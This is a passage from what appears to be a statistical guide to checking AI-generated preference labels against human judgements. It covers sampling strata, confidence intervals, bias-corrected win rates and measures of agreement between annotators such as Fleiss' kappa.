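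Preference pairs have no direct equivalent of the grade. If the builders shuffle the order of the two answers, a verdict of "A" is no more or less likely to be right than a verdict of "B", unless the labelling model has a position bias. It would be more promising to stratify by whether the verdict favours the longer answer, or the answer from the stronger generator. In Omni-Preference, the verdicts that favoured the weaker generator could well have an unusual error rate, and checking a batch of them separately would require no work beyond the checks themselves.

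### Score margin or disagreement between models

Dataset builders who want strata that predict labelling errors can usually group pairs by the gap between a labelling model's scores for the two answers, by whether several labelling models agreed, or by both.

Nedungadi and colleagues used the first, sorting 240 of their 350 pairs into four bins by the gap between one judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 5. Of the rest, 60 compared pictures by two different models, 35 compared two kinds of prompt, and 15 included a blank picture to catch careless annotators. A pair counted as a tie if an annotator marked both pictures as valid or neither. Where the two annotators agreed, 67% of pairs were ties when the gap was at most half a point, 50% in the two middle bins, and 34% when the gap was two points or more.

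The score margin is only loosely related to how similar two pictures look to people. Even at the widest margins, a third of the agreed verdicts were ties. The published breakdown covers ties but not the judge's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether labels with small margins are wrong more often.

Shang and colleagues used the second signal. To check labels for the safety of agents' actions, they chose 84 cases. All five models in the panel agreed on 38 of them, and only a majority agreed on the other 46. Three people labelled each case without seeing the models' verdicts. The panel's verdict matched the human one in 37 of the 38 unanimous cases (97%) and 29 of the 46 majority cases (63%). The pattern was the same for the other two kinds of label they checked. Across all three kinds, the panel matched the human verdict in 84 of 86 unanimous cases and 89 of 140 majority cases.

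Their overall figure for action safety, 66 out of 84 or 79%, depends on this mixture of cases. In a collection where the panel was unanimous 80% of the time, the same accuracies would give about 90%. Neyman allocation would then match the precision of a simple random sample with 41% fewer checks. For the score-margin strata with the accuracies assumed earlier, the reduction is only 11%. The comparison is rough because one set of figures is real and the other assumed, and because labelling an action safe or unsafe is a different task from choosing between two answers. Still, it suggests that disagreement between models is worth recording.

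The finished Omni-Preference dataset can't be stratified by model disagreement, because the filter kept only pairs on which both labelling models agreed. The main remaining basis for strata is the score margin. Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence than agreement among five, as the 17% of mismatches in the human check suggests. Builders who stratify by disagreement therefore still need to check many of the unanimous pairs, even though most of these checks will find no error.

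### How far chance could have moved the result

The usual 95% interval for a percentage adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. This works badly for small samples and for percentages near 0 or 100. For 37 right out of 38, it runs from 92% to 102%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. It consists of all the true accuracies $p$ for which the observed accuracy $\hat p$ would lie within 1.96 standard errors of $p$, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself. With $z = 1.96$ and $n$ checked pairs, its limits are

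$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval for the unanimous cases in AURA-Eval (37 out of 38) is 87% to 99.5%, so their true error rate could be as high as 13%. Shang and colleagues report a Wilson interval of 69% to 86% for their 66 out of 84.

In Omni-Preference, 82 of 100 image labels were correct, which gives a confidence interval of 73% to 88%. For the full sample, 249 of 300 labels were correct, and the interval is 78% to 87%. This second interval assumes that the population has the same mix of hard and easy pairs as the sample. The interval for the reweighted estimate should use the stratified variance instead. Under the assumptions above, that estimate is 86.9%, plus or minus 3.7 points.

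Confidence intervals widen quickly in subgroups. Nedungadi and colleagues had 35 pairs comparing two kinds of prompt, but the two annotators agreed on a winner in only seven. One kind of prompt won two of those seven, or 29%, with an interval of 4% to 71%. The researchers describe this comparison as underpowered.

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists. It matters as soon as someone compares two media, because intervals that overlap are often taken to mean that the media are equally easy to label. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

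$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

pairs. The published accuracies for images and audio were 82% and 85%. If those were the true values, a study would need about 2,400 pairs per medium to detect the difference reliably. With 100 per medium, the chance of detecting it is about 9%. A study of that size can reliably detect only something like 82% against 95%.

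The same 300 pairs could have settled a different question. To detect a gap between 74% on hard pairs and 92% on easy ones, a study needs only about 65 pairs of each kind, and Kong and colleagues had about 150 of each. Their sample was far too small to rank the media and easily large enough to reveal a gap of that size between hard and easy pairs, yet they published the results by medium. (Testing whether AI labels can replace human ones requires a separate calculation of sample size.)

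### More pairs or more annotators

A builder with money for 900 human judgements could have one person judge each of 900 pairs, or three people judge each of 300. Covering more pairs reduces sampling error, while having three people judge each pair reduces the error from individual annotators' slips.

Suppose there are no ties, each annotator independently matches a very large panel's verdict 90% of the time, and the AI label matches that verdict on 87% of pairs. Annotator errors then make the AI label look less accurate than it is, because a correct label counts as an error whenever the human reference is wrong.

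| Plan | Average measured accuracy | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 pairs, one annotator each | 79.6% | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 300 pairs, three annotators each | 84.9% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 180 pairs, five annotators each | 86.4% | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The total error combines the standard error with the distance from 87%. The 900-pair plan has the smallest standard error but the largest total error, because checking more pairs doesn't correct mistakes in the human reference. Going from one annotator to three helps a great deal, and adding two more helps only a little.

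Two people can judge every pair, with a third judging only the pairs on which they split. This gives the same majority verdicts as having all three judge everything, but takes fewer judgements. Under the assumptions above, the first two agree on 82% of pairs, so 900 judgements cover about 410 pairs instead of 300. However, the third annotator votes only on the difficult pairs, which complicates any calculation of agreement among the three.

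All of this assumes that the study is estimating how often the AI label matches the majority verdict. For some purposes, it is better to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person agrees with the label. The best plan is then to use one annotator per pair and as many pairs as possible, because disagreement between people is part of what the study measures rather than noise. The two percentages can differ, as in PlaylistEval, where individual ratings matched the AI labels 93% of the time and majority verdicts matched them 97% of the time.

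The model also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If a sound is so faint that most people miss it, the majority of five annotators will usually be wrong. Better headphones might fix this, but adding more annotators would not.

### Pairs that share a prompt or a video

Pairs that share a video provide less evidence than the formulas so far assume, because the formulas treat each checked pair as independent. If a labelling model misinterprets a clip, it will probably mislabel several pairs of answers about it, so checking the second and third pairs reveals less than checking the first. Pairs can also share an answer. Five answers to one question make ten pairs, and a mistake about one answer can affect the four pairs that contain it.

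Statisticians express the loss as a design effect. If each video contributes $m$ pairs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the correctness of two labels from the same video, the variance rises by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For example, if 300 pairs come from 100 videos, three from each, with a within-video correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6 and the pairs give about as much information as 188 independent ones. An interval that ignores this is too narrow. Taking several pairs from each video can still make sense when watching the video takes most of an annotator's time, because three verdicts on one clip may take little longer than one.

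Nedungadi and colleagues drew their sample by going through the prompts in turn, so that a handful of prompts could not dominate it. Of their 150 prompts, 149 appeared at least once among the 350 pairs.

Shang and colleagues accounted for the correlation when analyzing their main results, but not their human check. They had built 1,249 test items from 157 recordings of agents at work, about eight from each. For each agent, they compared how often it acted unsafely when a safe way to carry out the request existed and when none did. They calculated an interval for that difference with a bootstrap, which picks whole recordings at random with replacement, takes all the items built from each, and recalculates the difference. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In a validation study, researchers can resample prompts or videos in the same way without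 knowing the correlation.

### Correcting a win rate with the checked sample

Checked pairs are also useful after the dataset is finished. Developers often compare two chatbots by having an AI model pick the better answer on thousands of prompts and reporting the share each chatbot wins. The AI model's errors distort this win rate, but developers can correct for them using a sample of pairs judged by both people and the AI model.

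Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a different team from the one behind *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, adapt a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $\theta$ be the share of prompts on which people prefer the new chatbot. The AI model's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that it picks the new chatbot when people do. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it picks the old one when people do. The AI-measured win rate $\hat p$ then has the expected value

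$$\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term covers real wins that the AI model recognises, and the second covers losses that it wrongly records as wins. Solving for $\theta$ gives the bias-corrected estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The formula requires $q_0 + q_1 > 1$, so that the AI model does better than chance.

If the AI model's sensitivity and specificity are both 83% and the observed win rate is 60%, the corrected rate is $0.43 / 0.66$, or 65%. Out of 1,000 prompts, people would prefer the new chatbot on about 652. The AI model would correctly label 541 of these as wins and wrongly label 59 of the other 348 as wins, giving the observed total of 600. When the two error rates are equal, mistakes move the observed win rate towards 50% and make the better chatbot's lead look smaller.

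When the error rates are unequal, the raw figure can be even more misleading. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, which Lee and colleagues use in their simulations, an observed 60% corrects to exactly 50%, so the new chatbot's apparent lead comes entirely from the AI model's errors. This could happen if the new chatbot writes longer answers and the AI model has a length bias.

The correction therefore needs more than a single accuracy figure. The 83% for Omni-Preference could be an average of one accuracy on pairs where people preferred the stronger generator's answer and a much lower one on the rest. Reporting the two separately would require no extra annotation.

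Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so the interval for the corrected win rate has to allow for errors in both. With $n$ prompts judged by the AI model, and a checked sample that contains $m_1$ human-judged wins and $m_0$ losses, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{V_p + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,V_0 + \hat\theta^2\,V_1}{J^2}$$

Here $J$ is the denominator of the estimator above, and $V_p$, $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the variances of the three observed shares. Each variance equals the share times one minus the share, divided by the number of verdicts used to compute that share, which is $n$ for the win rate, $m_0$ for the specificity and $m_1$ for the sensitivity.

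AI verdicts are cheap, so a developer can make $n$ large enough to make the first term negligible. The other two terms depend on the human sample. All three grow when the AI model is inaccurate, because the denominator shrinks.

In simulations with 1,000 AI-judged items and 200 checked ones, the 95% intervals Lee and colleagues calculated with this approach contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw AI verdicts almost never did. They also tested the correction on six chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. It brought the bias close to zero for all six, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

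With intervals that wide, having people judge the two chatbots directly may be more precise. In the example with 83% sensitivity and specificity, 300 checked pairs and unlimited AI verdicts give a standard error of about 3.3 points. If people instead use those 300 judgements to compare the two chatbots, without any AI verdicts, the standard error is 2.8 points. Lee and colleagues show that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the AI-assisted estimate can be more precise only if both are above about 85%. At 90%, it is more precise for true win rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven AI models they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. A developer who already has a checked sample, or who wants to use one sample to compare many chatbots, may still prefer the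 correction because the human judgements can be reused.

Lee and colleagues also propose a way to divide the checked sample between wins and losses. It starts with a pilot of, say, ten human-judged wins and ten losses. From these, the developer estimates the AI model's two error rates, adding one success and one failure to each count so that a perfect pilot doesn't produce an error rate of zero. The rule then sets

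$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\hat p} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat q_0}{1-\hat q_1}}$$

so that more checks go to the kind of verdict that contributes more uncertainty. For instance, suppose the observed win rate is 40% and the AI model is right on seven of the ten losses and nine of the ten wins. The estimated error rates are 1/3 and 1/6, and out of 200 checks the rule assigns 136 to losses and 64 to wins. If the true specificity and sensitivity are 70% and 90%, the standard error falls from 6.4 points with an equal split to 5.6.

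The rule improves on an equal split, but most studies wouldn't otherwise use an equal split. A simple random sample of 200 from the same comparison would contain about 167 losses and 33 wins and have a standard error of 5.1 points, lower than with the rule. The rule is an approximation for AI models with high sensitivity and specificity, and it loses some of its advantage when these are lower. A quota of wins is also hard to fill, because nobody knows whether people will call a pair a win until they have judged it. Selecting pairs by the AI verdict instead would distort the estimates of sensitivity and specificity unless the developer reweighted them. The rule is most useful when a developer already has a large pool of human verdicts and needs to decide which of those pairs to run through the AI model.

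The correction doesn't require the checked sample to have the same win rate as the new comparison. A common alternative, used in prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and AI verdicts in the checked sample to the AI-measured win rate. This fails when the win rates differ. If the checked sample comes from two evenly matched chatbots and the AI model has equal error rates, its mistakes cancel and the average difference is zero. In the earlier example, this method would leave the observed 60% unchanged, although the true rate is 65%. When both sets of prompts come from the same comparison, the alternative works and can be more precise.

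The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from the checked sample to the new comparison. A different mix of easy and hard prompts, or a chatbot with an unusual style, could break this assumption. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the two rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the win rate within each group, and combining the results. This stratification needs enough checked pairs in every group. Lee and colleagues also treat the human verdict as the truth, so annotators' mistakes and disagreements carry over into the corrected win rate.

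## Fleiss' kappa and other measures of agreement between annotators

Validation studies report Fleiss' kappa alongside accuracy because annotators can agree by chance. Four annotators who tossed coins would produce a majority label on about five pairs in eight. Two studies whose annotators agree equally often can report very different kappas, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how the votes divide between the categories.

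### The formula, step by step

Cohen's kappa, published in 1960, measures agreement between two fixed annotators. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) extended the idea to any number of annotators. Fleiss' kappa requires every item to have the same number of labels, but different people may label different items, which suits crowdsourced labelling.

The calculation starts with the agreement within each item. Suppose $r$ annotators vote on item $i$, and $r_{ik}$ of them choose category $k$. The share of annotator pairs who gave the same vote is

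$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r(r-1)}$$

Four annotators form six pairs. If all four choose A, all six pairs agree and $P_i = 1$. If they split three to one, three of the six pairs agree and $P_i = 0.5$. If they split two to two, two pairs agree and $P_i = 1/3$.

The mean of $P_i$ over all items is the raw agreement, $\bar P$. Take 100 preference pairs, of which 80 are unanimous, 15 split three to one and 5 split two to two:

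$$\bar P = \frac{80 \times 1 + 15 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.333}{100} = 0.892$$

Next comes the agreement expected by chance. If $p_k$ is the share of all votes that went to category $k$, two votes drawn at random from the whole pool match with probability

$$P_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

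If the builders shuffled the two answers in each pair, about half of the 400 votes will go to A. Then $P_e = 0.5$ and kappa is 0.78. If they instead always listed the stronger model's answer as A, the same splits could occur with only 39 of the 400 votes going to B, for example if three of the unanimous pairs went to B. Chance agreement $P_e$ would then rise to $0.9025^2 + 0.0975^2 = 0.824$, and kappa would fall to 0.38.

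With shuffled answers and no ties, Fleiss' kappa reduces to $2\bar P - 1$, where $\bar P$ is the raw agreement. Kappa then adds no information beyond the raw agreement, and a kappa of 0.81 corresponds to 90.5% agreement.

### Why lopsided votes lower kappa

*Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020) reports that Feinstein and Cicchetti described several situations in 1990 in which kappa is very low although the annotators agree almost perfectly. Researchers often call this the kappa paradox, and it is common in checks of AI output, where most items pass.

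*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses pairs of situations to test whether AI assistants know when to apply a preference the user has stated before. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee, but in one of the two situations has only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Two annotators checked 200 such pairs.

| Judgement | Number of judgements | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
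| Should the preference guide the answer here? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Do the two situations form a properly controlled pair? | 200 | 99.5% | 0.000 |
| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.7% | 0.728 |

The highest defined kappa and the kappa of zero come from almost the same raw agreement, but chance agreement differs. On the first question it is about 50%, because the preference should, by design, guide the answer in about half of the situations. On the question about controlled pairs, one annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Someone who accepts every pair will agree with the second annotator on 99.5% of them whatever they contain, so observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is exactly 0. Where both annotators gave one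 and the same verdict to every item, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Researchers disagree about whether such low values are informative. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of bias in the economic guidance that language models give Indian users, omits Cohen's kappa for a check of translations into Hinglish. It treats kappa as uninformative there because the validators accepted nearly all of the translations. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), by contrast, treats a low kappa as evidence that three language models disagreed about which answers had a certain feature, even though they agreed that nearly all answers lacked it.

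The second reading is closer to what the formula measures. In the lopsided version of the worked example, take any vote for B and ask how often another annotator on the same pair also chose B. The answer is 44%. If the votes were unrelated, it would be 9.75%, the overall share of B. With two categories, kappa is the distance covered between that share and certainty:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.444 - 0.0975}{1 - 0.0975} = 0.38$$

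The same calculation for A gives 94% agreement. The annotators therefore agree much more on the common verdict than on the rare one, and the low kappa reflects this. Statisticians call the two percentages class-specific agreement. In *PairPref*, one annotator rejected three requests as unnatural or unanswerable and the other rejected six, with no overlap. Their class-specific agreement was 98.9% on acceptable requests and 0% on unacceptable ones. Lu and colleagues themselves caution that agreement on the dominant category doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions.

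A low kappa provides almost no evidence about agreement when annotators reject very few pairs. The kappa of 0 for controlled pairs depends on a single rejection, and it would have been 1 if the other annotator had rejected the same pair. *PairPref* can support the claim that annotators rarely rejected a pair, but it can't show whether they would recognise the same bad pairs.

Lopsided votes also magnify ordinary differences in agreement. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference dataset built from questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The dataset is called LegalRewardBench but is separate from the Chinese legal benchmark of the same name. Four language models, rather than people, labelled each answer on four points. A fixed rule then used the labels to determine which of two answers was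 better.

| Label | Answers | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model answer or abstain? | 2,400 | 99.9% | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Faithful to the source passages | 1,139 | 84.3% | 74.7% | 0.379 |
| Legally correct | 1,139 | 94.2% | 74.7% | 0.771 |
| Complete | 1,139 | 91.5% | 69.4% | 0.722 |

Franzone and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0.379 for faithfulness partly to high chance agreement, because 86% of answers were labelled "fully supported". But chance agreement is just as high for correctness, where kappa is 0.771. The labelling models disagreed more often about faithfulness, on 15.7% of comparisons against 5.8% for correctness. If chance agreement had been 50% for both labels, the same disagreement rates would have given kappas of 0.69 and 0.88, a much smaller gap.

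When the team rebuilt the preference pairs from the other models' labels, 91.7% of the 1,220 pairs kept their original winner and 1.2% reversed. The overall rate is high largely because 957 of the pairs depend only on whether an answer abstained, and the models almost never disagreed about that. The published figures imply that about 164 of the remaining 263 pairs, or 62%, kept their winner. Most of those that didn't presumably became ties.

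### What the votes are coded as

In a check of preference labels, kappa depends on how the researcher codes the votes. Suppose ties are not allowed and two annotators chosen at random agree on 90.5% of pairs. If the researcher codes the votes as A or B and they divide evenly, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.81. The researcher could also code the same votes as "matches the AI label" or "doesn't match". Raw agreement stays at 90.5%, because two annotators who choose the same answer either both match the label or both contradict it. But if 83% of votes match, chance agreement rises to $0.83^2 + 0.17^2 = 0.718$, and kappa falls to 0.66.

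Both figures are correct. The first measures agreement on which answer is better, relative to choosing by coin toss. The second measures agreement on which AI labels are wrong, relative to rejecting 17% of labels at random. Under the second coding, more accurate AI labels tend to lower kappa. If 95% of votes matched the AI label and raw agreement was still 90.5%, kappa would be zero.

Researchers therefore have to report what they coded. The kappa of 0.81 for Omni-Preference corresponds to about 90% raw agreement if Kong and colleagues coded which answer each annotator preferred, but to about 95% if they coded whether that preference matched the AI label.

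Shuffling the answers in preference pairs and coding the votes as A or B usually prevents lopsided votes. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead omits kappa because its validation sets are skewed on purpose, and uses measures that lopsided votes don't lower. In one set of 50 items based on financial questions, the annotators initially agreed on 49 preferences. That is a strong result whichever coefficient is used, although with 50 items the true agreement could be as low as about 90%.

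Measured agreement also depends on the unit of coding. In *PairPref*, annotators marked which of four candidate replies were acceptable in each situation. They agreed on 87.7% of individual replies, but on the complete set of acceptable replies in only 62% of situations.

### Ties

When annotators may answer "equal", the simplest approach is to treat it as a third category. This counts a disagreement between A and "equal" as heavily as one between A and B, although an annotator who sees no difference only half disagrees with one who prefers A.

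Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs. They both choose A on 38 pairs, B on 38 and "equal" on 4. On another 16, one says "equal" and the other picks a winner. On the last 4, they pick opposite winners. A and B receive the same number of votes.

| Treatment of ties | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|
| "Equal" is a third, unrelated category | 0.67 |
| "Equal" lies halfway between A and B, and disagreements count by squared distance | 0.82 |
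| Pairs with any "equal" vote are left out | 0.90 |

The last option makes the annotators look most consistent, because it removes the pairs they had doubts about. Coding each vote as a match or mismatch with the AI label creates a different problem when that label is always A or B. A vote for "equal" and a vote for the other answer both become mismatches, so two annotators who gave different verdicts count as agreeing. *Measurement in Health and Disease* explains that merging categories raises both the observed and the expected agreement, so kappa may rise or fall.

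In *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026), five people compared 96 pairs of AI-written drama scripts, with "hard to distinguish" as a third option. All five agreed on 54 pairs, four agreed on 20, three agreed on 21, and one pair split two, two and one. Raw agreement was therefore between 76% and 78%, and Fleiss' kappa over the three categories was 0.558. These figures imply chance agreement of 45% to 50%. Chance agreement would be 50% if the annotators had used only two categories, equally often, so they seem to have used the third option rarely.

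### Other definitions of chance

Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and most of their successors share the same formula and differ only in how they calculate $P_e$.

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own vote shares. If one annotator chooses A 60% of the time and the other chooses it 40% of the time, chance agreement is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Scott's pi, from 1955, pools the votes first, which gives shares of 50% each and chance agreement of 0.50. With raw agreement of 70%, Cohen's kappa is 0.42 and Scott's pi is 0.40.

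Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi usually differ only slightly, but they reflect different choices about what to count as disagreement. Cohen's kappa allows for each annotator's lean towards A when calculating chance agreement, while Scott's pi treats differences in lean as disagreement. Banerjee et al. (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, note that a version of kappa that assumes all annotators share the same underlying rate is algebraically equivalent to Scott's pi. This assumption is reasonable for preference labels when any member of a pool might have judged any pair. Gwet points out that Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, reduces to Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators.

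Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

When every item has the same number of votes and the categories have no order, Krippendorff's alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, differing only by a correction for small samples. Unlike kappa, alpha accepts items with missing votes and can count some disagreements as smaller than others. The 0.82 in the table on ties is an alpha with squared distances.

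PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) ignores the vote shares and assumes that chance would spread votes evenly over the categories. With $q$ categories, it is

$$\frac{q\bar P - 1}{q - 1}$$

For two categories this is again $2\bar P - 1$, so PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale.

Gwet proposed his own coefficient, AC1, in 2008. He assumes that annotators judge most items properly and guess on some, so that agreement is due to luck only where someone guessed. How evenly the votes spread over the categories serves as a sign of how much guessing took place. Chance agreement becomes

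$$P_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

If nearly all votes go to one category, the estimated amount of guessing is small, and so is the chance agreement $P_e$. With two categories, $P_e$ is at most 0.5, whereas in Fleiss' kappa it is at least 0.5.

The table applies these definitions to the 100 pairs from the start of this section.

| Measure | Source of chance agreement | Suitable for | Even votes | 39 of 400 votes for B |
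|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own vote shares | Two fixed annotators | needs individual votes | needs individual votes |
| Fleiss' kappa (Scott's pi for two annotators) | Pooled vote shares | Interchangeable annotators, equal numbers of votes | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled vote shares, with a small-sample correction | Missing votes, ordered categories | 0.78 | 0.39 |
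| PABAK | Equal use of all categories | Restating raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| AC1 | Guessing, inferred from the spread of votes | Lopsided votes, if annotators judged each item on its merits | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The choice of measure makes no real difference when votes divide evenly, but when votes are lopsided the results range from 0.38 to 0.87, and AC1 is higher than it was for even votes. Because of its assumption about guessing, AC1 would also be misleadingly high for annotators who accept almost everything out of habit, since their votes are lopsided too. On the answerability question in *PairPref*, AC1 is 0.98, although the annotators never rejected the same request.

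Reporting several measures takes little extra work. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, Cohen's kappa for every pair of judges and raw agreement, so that readers can distinguish inconsistent judging from the effect of imbalanced labels. With two categories, raw agreement and the vote shares are enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa, PABAK and AC1.

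### "Substantial" agreement

Many papers describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch chose these cut-offs by personal judgement and gave no evidence for them. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* instead uses 0.60 as the threshold for strong agreement, and notes that many texts use 0.80.

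In the worked example, the same raw agreement is "substantial" when votes are split evenly between the categories and "fair" when most fall in one. The labels also mean different things for different coefficients. *RupeeBias* describes its PABAK values as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, but with two categories PABAK reaches 0.81 whenever raw agreement reaches 90.5%, even if the annotators never agree that an item belongs in the rarer category.

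A useful threshold for agreement would depend on what the labels are for. Agreement on 85% of close preference pairs may be enough to estimate how often AI labels match human taste, but 85% would be poor agreement on whether a picture contains a dog.

### An interval for kappa

Formulas for the standard error of kappa have often been wrong or misused. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, found that the formulas then in use for two annotators were wrong. Fleiss's 1971 formula for many annotators was also wrong, and he and two colleagues replaced it in 1979. The replacement is valid only for testing whether annotators agree beyond chance, because its derivation assumes that they don't. Gwet found that researchers and software packages, including SPSS, nevertheless use it to express the precision of kappa.

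He simulated seven annotators and five categories with a true kappa of 0.56, and drew 100,000 samples of each size. For samples of 50 items, 95% intervals based on the 1979 formula contained the true value only 56% of the time. His own formula achieved 94.9%. With $n$ items, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\kappa) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i(\kappa_i^* - \hat\kappa)^2$$

$$\kappa_i^* = \frac{P_i - P_e}{1-P_e} - 2(1-\hat\kappa)\,\frac{P_{e|i} - P_e}{1-P_e}$$

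where $P_{e|i} = \sum_k p_k r_{ik}/r$. The first term of $\kappa_i^*$ is the kappa of a single item. The second allows for the fact that the vote shares are themselves estimates.

For the 100 pairs with even votes, this gives a standard error of 0.044 and an interval of 0.70 to 0.87, which includes values labelled both "substantial" and "almost perfect". With lopsided votes, the standard error is 0.115 and the interval is 0.16 to 0.61. Three quarters of the variance in this second case comes from the three pairs on which everyone chose B. The 1979 formula gives 0.041 in both cases because, with two categories, it depends only on the number of pairs and annotators.

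A bootstrap, like the one in AURA-Eval, needs no formula. The researcher resamples the 100 checked pairs, keeping all four votes on each pair together, and recalculates the vote shares and kappa each time. Lu and colleagues resampled complete test pairs 5,000 times, keeping the two situations in each pair together, and obtained an interval of 0.965 to 1.000 for their kappa of 0.985.

The bootstrap also shows how unstable kappa is when one verdict is rare. In the lopsided example, about 5% of the resamples contain none of the three pairs that went unanimously to B, and kappa in those is typically around 0.14. The method fails in extreme cases, such as the *PairPref* question with a single rejection, where kappa is either 0 or undefined in every resample. The interval would have no width, which suggests certainty about a figure that one vote could have changed to 1.

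Resampling pairs doesn't account for the choice of annotators. In a second set of 135 script pairs, Zhang and Su worked out what every smaller panel drawn from their five annotators would have decided. On the 21 pairs with a three-to-two vote, panels of three reversed the full panel's verdict 30% of the time. On pairs where at least four annotators agreed, no panel of three could reverse the verdict. A single kappa for the whole sample doesn't identify the pairs with narrow majorities, so the vote counts are worth publishing too.

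### Agreement among people and agreement with the AI label

Kappa among the annotators does not measure whether the AI labels are right. If someone reversed every AI label in a dataset without ties, an accuracy of 83% would become 17%, but kappa calculated from votes coded A or B would stay the same.

Some studies nevertheless combine agreement among people and agreement with the AI in a single figure. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses Fleiss' kappa as its main measure of overall agreement, with two people and the language model as the three raters. Kappa can have the same value in two very different situations. In the first, two people agree on 95% of preference pairs, and the model disagrees with both of them on 20% of all pairs. In the second, the people agree on only 75% of pairs, and the model agrees with them whenever they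 agree with each other. All three raters agree on 75% of pairs in both cases, and kappa is 0.67 if the votes overall are split evenly between the two options. Yet the model is often wrong in the first case and does as well as anyone could in the second. The transport study also calculates Cohen's kappa for two raters at a time, which can distinguish the two cases.

Comparing experts' agreement with a model to their agreement with each other can mislead, even when a study reports the two separately. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a language model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents at work. The experts agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. The study uses this comparison as evidence that the model's annotations are about as good as an expert's, although Cohen's kappa among the experts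 was only 0.067.

The experts apparently marked each annotation as correct or incorrect, so their agreement with the model is the share they marked correct. Experts who marked 95.7% correct at random would agree with each other 91.8% of the time, slightly less than these experts did. For any acceptance rate between 50% and 100%, people who accept at random agree with the model more often than with each other. Comparing the two agreement rates therefore doesn't support the claim that the model was right about 96% of the time, though it may well have been. The low kappa indicates that the experts rarely agreed on which annotations were wrong.

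A chance-corrected coefficient can also describe agreement between the AI and people, so its meaning depends on who the raters were. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) used Scott's pi to compare a language model's verdicts with human ones on whether AI-generated text, images, audio and video were correct. Raw agreement was highest for video, at 74.4%, compared with 73.6% for audio. But Scott's pi was lower for video (0.31) than for audio (0.45), because the verdicts on video were more lopsided.

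Pi was 0.41 with all four media pooled, but the average of the four separate values, weighted by the number of verdicts, is only 0.34. The share of outputs judged correct apparently differed between media. If both the model and the people pass most outputs in one medium and fail most in another, this raises the pooled pi, even if they disagree about which outputs within each medium are correct.

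## Comparing AI labels with human-only labelling

An accuracy of 83% could be poor or excellent, depending on how often one careful person would match the same majority label. Measuring this requires judgements from people who did not see the AI's verdict. Several research teams have published such judgements for preference pairs, and in most cases people agreed far less often than the four annotators who checked Omni-Preference.

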